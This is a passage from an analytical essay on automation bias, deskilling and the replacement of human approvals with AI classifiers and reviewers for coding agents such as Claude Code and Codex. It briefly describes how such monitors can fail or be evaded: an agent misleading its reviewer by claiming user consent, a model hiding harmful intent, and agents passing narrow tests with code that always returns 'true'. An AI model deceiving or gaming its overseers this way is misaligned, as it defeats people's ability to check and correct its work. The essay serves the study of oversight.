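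Cheek also accepts much of what a cautious company would want. Cheek doesn't apply the argument to every decision, and reserves people's time for cases where delegation could do harm even with guardrails. Cheek also warns of a "reliability tax", a period in which auditing an agent takes longer than doing the work and things become "slower and riskier". Companies that get through this validation can then trust the agent. That puts at least some of the burden of proof on automation, although Cheek doesn't specify how much validation is enough. At an error rate of one in 2,000, a company could easily stop auditing before it saw an error.

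DORA's finding is also limited to approval by people outside the team. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes instead, which is still a human checkpoint. The finding therefore supports replacing a distant committee with someone who knows the code, but not removing people altogether. It is a correlation, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up formal approval.

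### Can anyone prove a negative?

Forrester's objection to Shopify's hiring rule, that nobody can prove a negative, is too strong if taken literally. A team could test an agent on 200 past cases and count its mistakes. If the company had said it would tolerate a 2% failure rate and the agent got 30 cases wrong, the team would have shown that the agent wasn't reliable enough.

Part of Forrester's case is also out of date. It argued in 2025 that most AI was helping workers, not replacing them, and that the promise of agents was still mostly in the future. Now that agents write most of the code at some companies, a manager can run the test.

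The objection is much stronger for rare errors. If one case in 2,000 goes badly wrong, a 200-case test has only about a 10% chance of including one. The sample would probably contain no such error, so the team would report that the agent did everything correctly and would lose the argument.

But the people who want to remove a checkpoint also have to prove a negative, namely that the agent won't make a harmful mistake nobody has seen yet. Forrester's objection therefore applies to both sides and can't by itself justify a default in favour of people.

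The size of the possible loss is a better guide. Suppose the agent changes the wording on receipts, and a bad mistake costs $500. After 1,000 changes without an error, a perfect reviewer would save only $1.50 per change on average, even at the pessimistic error rate of 3 in 1,000. The company can drop the $6 review without knowing how good the reviewer is. But if a mistake in the refund code could cost $5 million, a reviewer who catches just one error in 100 would save an average of $25 per change at the original error rate. The company should keep that review until someone produces strong evidence against it.

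That leaves a wide middle range where the answer depends on the catch rate, which most companies don't know. Rasmussen gives defenders of human checks a reason to want it measured, arguing that working close to a known safety limit may be safer than relying on a wide margin that wears away unnoticed. A company could measure the catch rate without waiting for real mistakes by planting 100 known errors among its payment changes and counting how many the reviewer finds. That would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 40% of errors from one who catches 10%. The test would probably overstate the reviewer's usual catch rate, since people look harder when errors turn up often.

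## How well do people catch AI errors, and does the skill last?

Since the 1990s, researchers have planted errors in automated work and counted how many of the errors people catch. In recent experiments, people who checked AI output usually caught fewer than half of its errors, even though errors were far more common than they would be in a live payment system.

### Why watching is harder than doing

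Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about industrial plants, described the ironies of automation. Designers automate a process but keep an operator to watch it and take over if it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. Bainbridge adds, in a passage quoted by Inner Airmanship (2018), that operators are left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an "arbitrary collection of tasks".

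An engineer at the payments company would be in this position if an agent wrote every routine fix and handed over only the problems it could not handle.

In a 1999 study by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students worked on a simplified flight simulator, some with an automated aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with only 3% for students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves. Missing a problem because an automated system did not flag it is called an omission error. Students with the aid also made commission errors, which means they acted on wrong automated advice. They followed the aid's bad advice about 65% of the time, although instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

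The results of the students without the aid show that the task itself was easy. The students with the aid had the same gauges but mostly stopped watching them.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their explanation: both over-reliance on automation and the failure to verify its advice result from how people allocate their attention. If an aid is nearly always right, people rarely find an error by checking it, so they put their effort into other work. This is often sensible, but it means that an agent that makes fewer mistakes may get less scrutiny for each one.

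### Doctors with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

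Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so the gap on those three may have been about twice as large. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 30% of participants did not, according to NEJM Clinician.

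*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

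Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice, so they don't show how the doctors would have done with no advice. Good advice presumably raised scores, so part of each gap would come from losing that help. A better test records what the doctor thinks before seeing the AI's answer.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%).

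Whether physicians kept their own correct answer depended heavily on how they judged the AI's citations. They abandoned it in 2 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 15 of 23 when they thought a source did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that links to evidence will make review safer, because the links can be just as persuasive when the answer is wrong.

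Doctors may also agree with a wrong answer because the case is hard. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted readings, in which the AI was wrong 120 times. The pathologist made the same error as the AI in 93 of those 120 readings. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also got the case wrong without the AI. The other 12 changed from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, while 477 readings elsewhere in the trial changed from incorrect to correct.

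Automation bias therefore explains few of the errors these pathologists let through. They were still a weak checkpoint, because they disagreed with the AI on at most 27 of its 120 errors, or 23%. Companies that add a human reviewer often assume the person will make mistakes on different cases from the software, but here both mostly made mistakes on the same ones.

### Code that looks fine

An experiment on programmers resembles the payment change more closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent that edited the files directly. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had an obvious defect that made the automated checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, so the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers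 had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one of the silent defects, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing one charge with an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should come to zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), close to the hypothetical reviewer's 40% catch rate. The rate varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task, so a company that tested its reviewers with only one kind of planted error could get a result far above or below their overall rate.

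Few people simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automated checks, and Dissanayake and colleagues traced where it went wrong. In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, participants tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. But in five of the 35, the participant looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. (Two of the 28 fixes came from participants who found the defect without a targeted test.)

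Participants who missed the defect would have looked diligent to a manager, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%). Their average confidence was almost the same when they fixed the defect, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor way to find out which approvals need a second look. Asking how thoroughly they checked was a little more useful, since participants rated their thoroughness at an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

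Time was a clearer sign of whether participants caught the defect. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code, so five more minutes wouldn't necessarily have changed the result for the other 43. Participants who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

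In the most quoted finding, participants fixed a silent defect 50% of the time when it came immediately after a task where the checks had failed, but only 9% of the time when one correct task came in between. If attention really fades after a single success, a reviewer who sees thousands of good payment changes between bad ones has little chance of catching the bad ones.

But the 50% is 12 of 24 tasks, from 12 people, and the 9% is 1 of 11, from six people. One more fixed defect in the smaller group would have doubled its rate to 18%. Even if the tasks were independent, 1 in 11 would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 40%. The difference only just reached statistical significance. Across all task orders, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

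In the same experiment, participants' success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they chose better tests and understood the results better. One participant said the feedback made them suspect "a trap in the questions", so some of the improvement may have come from working out what the experiment was about.

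### Does it matter if the AI is an "employee"?

Some companies now give an AI agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reported that managers found fewer errors in a document when they believed an AI employee had written it. Staff at the consultancy BCG ran the study with Emma Wiles of Boston University, and BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) put the reduction at 18%.

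The original research found no such effect for managers in general. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 813 of whom completed the experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had drafted the documents, another that ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them, and a third that Alex, a human employee, had. On average, the stated author made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Managers in the AI tool group caught about 41% of the errors.

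The effect appeared among the 23% of surveyed managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts. For them, the "AI employee" label lowered a combined score for finding real errors and avoiding false alarms by 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. With the label, they also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

Krass explains this distinction in the MIT article *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, but Rogelberg and BCG leave it out. The distinction changes what a company should conclude. If the finding is right, a new label would do little at a company where AI employees are still a novelty, but it might do harm once people take the idea seriously, which is also when it would be hardest to undo.

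Even the narrower finding calls for caution. If 23% of those who finished the experiment came from companies with agents on their organisation charts, each label had only about 60 of these managers. Such companies are also larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own AI use did not produce the same pattern. The public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan is not public. A replication that set out to recruit these managers would resolve much of the uncertainty.

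The same managers were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another reviewer, from a base of 50%. In Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles said they were "kicking it down the road". That may be unfair, because many of them seem to have known that they had checked the documents less well. The experiment paid managers for requesting a second review if they had caught less than half of the errors, and charged them if they had caught more. Managers in this group who saw the "AI employee" label made the right choice more often than those who saw the "AI tool" label.

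### What makes people check more carefully?

Accountability can help, depending on what people are accountable for. In a follow-up to the flight simulator experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. A rule that puts an engineer's name on every change, like the one Greg Brockman proposed at OpenAI, might therefore improve review, though this is less likely if the company mainly judges that engineer on how quickly changes go live.

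People miss more errors when they are busy. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people were much better at spotting failures in an automated system when monitoring was their only task than when they had others to do as well. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* described the same thing at work. One said of rushing, "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality."

Expertise only partly protects people from AI errors. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no difference. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did best but still misread more than half of the mammograms. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer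 more to AI when its output is harder to verify. This is a concern when agents can write more code than anyone has time to follow.

Explaining an AI's recommendations does not reliably protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

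Reviewers might also do better if they formed their own view before seeing the AI's. This probably helps them notice a disagreement, but they must still decide who is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it first. However, the dermatologists wrote down their own answers first and still gave up 17 of the 48 that were right when the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements beat conventional resources, so doctors did not have to go first to benefit.

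Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw an accuracy rating from other AI models for each recommendation.

### Do reviewers lose the skill?

All of these experiments test people who learned their work before AI took over much of it. The longer-term worry is deskilling, which means losing an ability through lack of practice after a task is automated.

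The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

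Rapid deskilling may not fully explain those figures, because the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may have differed too. AI usually raises detection rates in trials, but in the second period even doctors who had AI found growths in only 25.3% of patients, below the rate before AI arrived. Unless three months had damaged the doctors' skills so badly that AI could not make up for it, something about the patients or the working conditions had probably changed.

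The finding still deserves a proper test, because a real loss of six percentage points would mean missed growths whenever the AI was unavailable.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin on people who, unlike experienced doctors, were still learning the skill. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete a task with a Python library new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The assistant group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs most.

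How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who left the coding to it generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain ideas scored 65% or more. Shen and Tamkin did not assign these habits at random, and keener learners may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the task, so the experiment shows that people learned less that day, but not whether they would catch up within a year. The assistant answered questions in a chat window. If an agent did the whole task, engineers would have even less to learn from unless they deliberately studied its work.

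A company that stops hiring beginners trains no new experts and will eventually run short of them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford analysed American payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up much better. AI may have caused only part of the fall, because interest rates rose over the same period and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

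A hiring rule like Shopify's could add to it. Managers who must show that AI can't do a job will find this harder for junior posts, since juniors usually get the simple, well-defined tasks that agents do best. Hiring a junior now could provide someone able to review refund code in 2032, but the only test in Lütke's memo is whether AI can do the work now. Individual companies also have little reason to pay for a junior engineer's training, because the engineer may leave for a competitor as soon as it is complete.

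None of this evidence directly measures whether people who review AI work stay able to catch its errors. The colonoscopy study measured how well doctors found growths themselves, and the Anthropic experiment measured what engineers had learned. A direct test would assign some engineers to write code and others to review an agent's code, then, a year later, compare how many planted errors each group catches.

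### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in two ways. Within a session, approval fatigue sets in because an agent produces more plans, tool calls and code than a person can follow. Over months or years, the person does less of the underlying work and loses the knowledge to judge it. In their account, greater use of agents increases the need for oversight while making overseers less capable.

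Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. A tired reviewer may approve a confident summary without reading the details, and if the developer counts that as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to approve. The next version is then harder to oversee, even if its work has not improved. This is a hypothesis, and they do not show that it has happened to a deployed agent.

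Experiments on attention support the first part of the argument well. The second part is plausible but rests on weaker evidence. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that doesn't show that people who review an agent's work become worse reviewers. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* got better with practice, at least over one session in which they learned what they had missed. Most reviewers never get that feedback. If an engineer approves a bad payment change and nobody connects the later incident to that approval, the engineer won't learn that the quick approval was a mistake.

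Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to settle into good habits. The difference between the tools is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users may already be adapting by shifting from approving to monitoring.

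A more serious complication is that people also reject good advice. Chanda and colleagues point out that if their physicians had simply been deferring to the AI, they would have accepted nearly all of its correct advice. In fact, physicians who had started with a wrong answer accepted the AI's correct one only 64% of the time. The published counts also make it possible to work out how the physicians performed as a check on the AI:

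| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| AI wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians caught 31 of the AI's 92 errors (34%). They also gave a wrong final answer 67 times when the AI had been right. The AI alone would have scored 87.5%, while physicians with its help scored 82.6%. The questions came from public collections that the AI may have seen in training, which would inflate its score. Real patients are also harder to assess than multiple-choice questions.

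In other trials, too, doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases with or without access to an AI model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access scored 76%, those without scored 74%, and the AI alone scored 16 percentage points higher than those without. The 2026 trial of first and second opinions also found no advantage for doctors with AI over the AI alone.

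A company that responds to automation bias by telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore make its decisions worse overall. How much that matters depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does. A patient suffers if the doctor overrules a correct diagnosis, but a payment change that an engineer wrongly rejects usually just gets another review. If the 31 caught errors had been faulty refund changes that would have cost $50,000 each, and the 67 wrong rejections had each cost $500 in delay, the reviewers would have saved about $1.5 million, despite being less accurate than the AI.

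Some skills may also stop being necessary. An engineer who forgets the syntax of a programming language has lost little if an agent always writes the code. To find the refund defect in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants had to know that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out, and they could test that without writing the function. Companies might do better to protect this knowledge of what the system should do than to make everyone practise writing code. But engineers have mostly gained that knowledge by writing and fixing code, and nobody yet knows how well they would learn it from reviewing alone.

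Deskilling can coincide with fewer accidents. Suppose the payment agent improves from one serious error in 2,000 changes to one in 20,000, while the reviewer's catch rate drops from 40% to 10% for lack of practice. Uncaught errors still fall from 30 to 4.5 in every 100,000 changes. But the value of the review falls from $10 per change to 25 cents, so a company that was right to keep the $6 review before would now be right to drop it. The company would then face a worse version of Bainbridge's problem. When a rare bad change did go live, it would need someone to work out what had gone wrong and stop it, after years of giving its engineers fewer reasons to learn how.

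## Do automated checks outperform the human approvals they replace?

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code subscribers to approve the agent's actions one at a time and had another AI model review them instead. In the company's main test, that model stopped 89% of dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. But the people in the test were clicking through prompts while doing other work, so the result may not apply to an engineer whose job is to review a release.

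### How the default changed

Claude Code used to ask before most actions that edited files, ran commands or reached the network. Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't damage real systems. Anthropic opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026).

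Enterprise customers kept manual approval at first so that their administrators could review the change. On 28 September, Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan, including theirs. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside guide, confirms this and lists the exceptions. Sessions still start with manual approval at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and when a script runs Claude Code with no user present.

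Claude Code is stricter by default when no user is present. In unattended runs, it denies any action that needs approval unless the company using it has allowed the action in advance or chosen auto mode. When a user is present, the same action goes ahead if the automated reviewer accepts it. Anthropic may be counting on the user to interrupt, but that only helps if the user is watching and the action lasts long enough to be stopped.

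In October, Anthropic extended the change beyond programming by turning auto mode on by default in Claude Science, its tool for scientific work. It announced in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most Claude apps would follow in the last week of October for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before auto mode became the default for their organisations. The test results in that article cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well an automated reviewer works when Claude is answering email or filling in a web form.

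### What happens to each action

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to fix the duplicate-charge code. Anthropic describes a fixed order for deciding what the agent may do:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the engineer or the company has written. A rule can allow an action, block it or force a question to the user.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions for sensitive files.
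3. It sends nearly everything else, including most commands and network requests, to a classifier. By default this is a separate AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.
4. If the classifier accepts the action, the action runs. If not, the agent learns why and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. The user therefore decides the cases that the classifier found most suspicious. People may look harder at a rare prompt than at the fiftieth of the day, but Anthropic gives no figures for how well users handle these cases.

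The classifier receives the user's requests and the actions the agent is attempting, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed.

By default, the classifier blocks the agent from releasing to live systems, permanently deleting files that existed before the session, and merging pull requests that no human has approved. At many companies, the payment fix would therefore need a person's approval. But Anthropic now lets the agent push code straight to a project's main branch, which its earlier rules treated as bypassing review. If the payments company automatically releases whatever reaches that branch, the fix could go live without anyone's approval. To prevent that, the company would have to protect the branch or write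 a rule requiring Claude Code to ask first.

Auto mode also doesn't check whether the new code is correct, because the agent can edit project files without involving the classifier. The classifier might stop the agent from deleting the company's refund records, but it would not check for a function that ignores refunds, which was one of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

### The test with 1,053 people

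Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while the classifier blocked 937, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

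| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the tester to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse on the commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5% of those 116 commands, compared with about 15% of the commands that it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably looked harmless to both, much as the pathologists and their AI tended to get the same cases wrong.

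The earlier payment example gives a rough value for those six catches. Suppose one change in 2,000 contains a serious error, and the company loses $50,000 for each error that gets through. A reviewer who adds 0.6 percentage points to the catch rate then saves about 14 cents per change, but the review costs $6. If each error costs $5 million, the same reviewer saves about $14 per change, and the company should keep the reviewer even though they almost never catch anything.

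Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of it may be due to which testers remained in the comparison.

Fatigue can't explain most of the gap between people and the classifier, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. A company that cut its approval prompts to a handful a day might get its staff back to catching 17% of them. To do much better, it would have to change what staff see or how seriously they take it.

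### Would people do better at work?

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had wiped out everything. An engineer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read the prompt. The testers had also come to write code, and the prompts interrupted them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, where getting the code right was the whole task, participants fixed 39% of silent defects. The two experiments measured different skills, but an engineer who reviews one payment release a day is more like the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* than like someone on their fiftieth prompt.

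However, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so some users may be even less attentive at home than the testers were.

The test may also have favored the classifier. A large part of the classifier's job is comparing actions with requests, and the dangerous command may have had little to do with the tester's request because it replaced an ordinary one. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the comparison and did not list the commands, so other researchers can't check whether the commands resembled the examples in the classifier's instructions.

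The classifier also seems to let most harmless actions through, without which a high catch rate would mean little. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A fast filter first decides whether to block an action, erring on the side of blocking, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. On its own, the filter would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The slower stage removed most of those false alarms, but Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange, because that stage also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

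In outside tests that Anthropic arranged, the classifier missed 12% of Apollo Research's attacks before improvements and 7% after, and none of Trajectory Labs' 720 attack attempts succeeded.

### Do users really approve everything?

Outside the test, users approve 97% of individual permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A high approval rate can't establish reflexive approval on its own, as with Britain's change advisory boards.

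Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of single prompts. Users often reject a plan just because they want a different one, so the difference doesn't reflect attention alone. It does show that users will say no when asked about what they want, which they know better than any classifier does.

By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had already written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Auto mode would add a check for these users, and it suspends the broadest of their rules while it is on. But anyone who had set Claude Code to start with the checks off keeps that setting unless they accept a one-time offer to change it, so the new default was least likely to reach the least protected users.

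### What happened in real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and used a model to grade how much harm the agent had done in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm at the level of deleting rows from a live database, without an explicit request, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

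These figures come from real work, unlike those from the test with paid testers, but they are weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced, or may have kept it for safer jobs. Auto mode sessions might also have contained more work, which would make the lower rate more impressive.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode. Then about six per 10,000 sessions would be harmful under manual approval and seven in auto mode, so the mode with the lower percentage would have slightly more harmful sessions. Anthropic did not publish how often the system flagged each kind of session, or how well the model's grades matched those of people. It could answer the main question by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the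 other, and it has enough users to get a result soon.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Its earlier advice in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* went further, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approve every action.

Even from a company whose testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, this advice makes sense if high-stakes changes are rare, the reviewer knows the system, and a mistake is very expensive. It would not help a payments company that sent every high-stakes change to an engineer who was also answering hundreds of other prompts.

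### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex but gave it fewer decisions to make. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't freely use the network. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a second AI agent decide whether to approve these requests in place of the user.

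*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 Codex actions in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

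Much of the protection comes from the sandbox, which limits those 9,280 actions whether or not any model detects a danger. The payments company could do something similar by giving the agent a copy of the refund code with no connection to real accounts. The agent could then make mistakes without refunding anyone, and the company could concentrate its checks at release.

Trębacz and colleagues did not test people on the same actions as the automated reviewer, so their results can't show whether it is better than the users it replaces. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the sampled real requests, all of which users had also approved, so it evidently doesn't get in the way much. But if those users were approving requests without checking them, agreeing with them is no sign of good judgement. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

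OpenAI's developer documentation for Codex lists the user as the default reviewer and Auto-review as an option. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and should not serve as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

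### Hidden tests at StrongDM

StrongDM, whose AI team doesn't let people write or review code, relies on testing what the finished software does. Ordinary tests had a weakness when agents could see them. As McCarthy notes in an account of the project, an agent can pass a narrow test with code that always returns "true".

The team therefore wrote "scenarios", each describing a task a user would try to complete from start to finish. They work much like the data researchers hold back to test a model. An AI model estimates what share of the attempts would probably satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Okta so it could run many scenarios without touching real accounts.

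This method can find mistakes that auto mode and Auto-review were not built to look for. For example, a scenario in which a shop refunds a charge in full would expose code that ignored refunds. A person who writes that scenario once can apply their knowledge to every later version of the code without staying alert through thousands of approvals.

However, the scenarios can only catch problems that someone has thought to include. If nobody at the payments company wrote a scenario about refunds in foreign currencies, the agent's Friday evening change could pass them all and still be wrong. A human reviewer might or might not think of the missing case while reading the code. McCarthy gives no catch rate, so StrongDM's tests can't be compared with the reviewers it did without.

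### When the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake

An AI reviewer often comes from the same company as the agent it checks. Claude Sonnet 5 reviews the actions of other Claude models, and when it is unavailable, Claude Code usually falls back on the model already doing the work. The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, another OpenAI model. If the agent and reviewer have learned the same wrong idea about how refunds work, the reviewer may approve the agent's mistake.

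AI models also tend to favour their own writing, often scoring it above text that human judges consider equally good. This finding is about written text, so it doesn't show that a classifier would overlook a command that deletes a database. The bias is more worrying for code review, where the reviewer has to judge how good an approach is as well as whether it is dangerous.

Companies can now use one family of models at several stages. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* describes a product in which Claude reviews pull requests, handles fixes and applies a team's approval policy. A team could have Claude write the payment fix, approve the commands involved and review the result.

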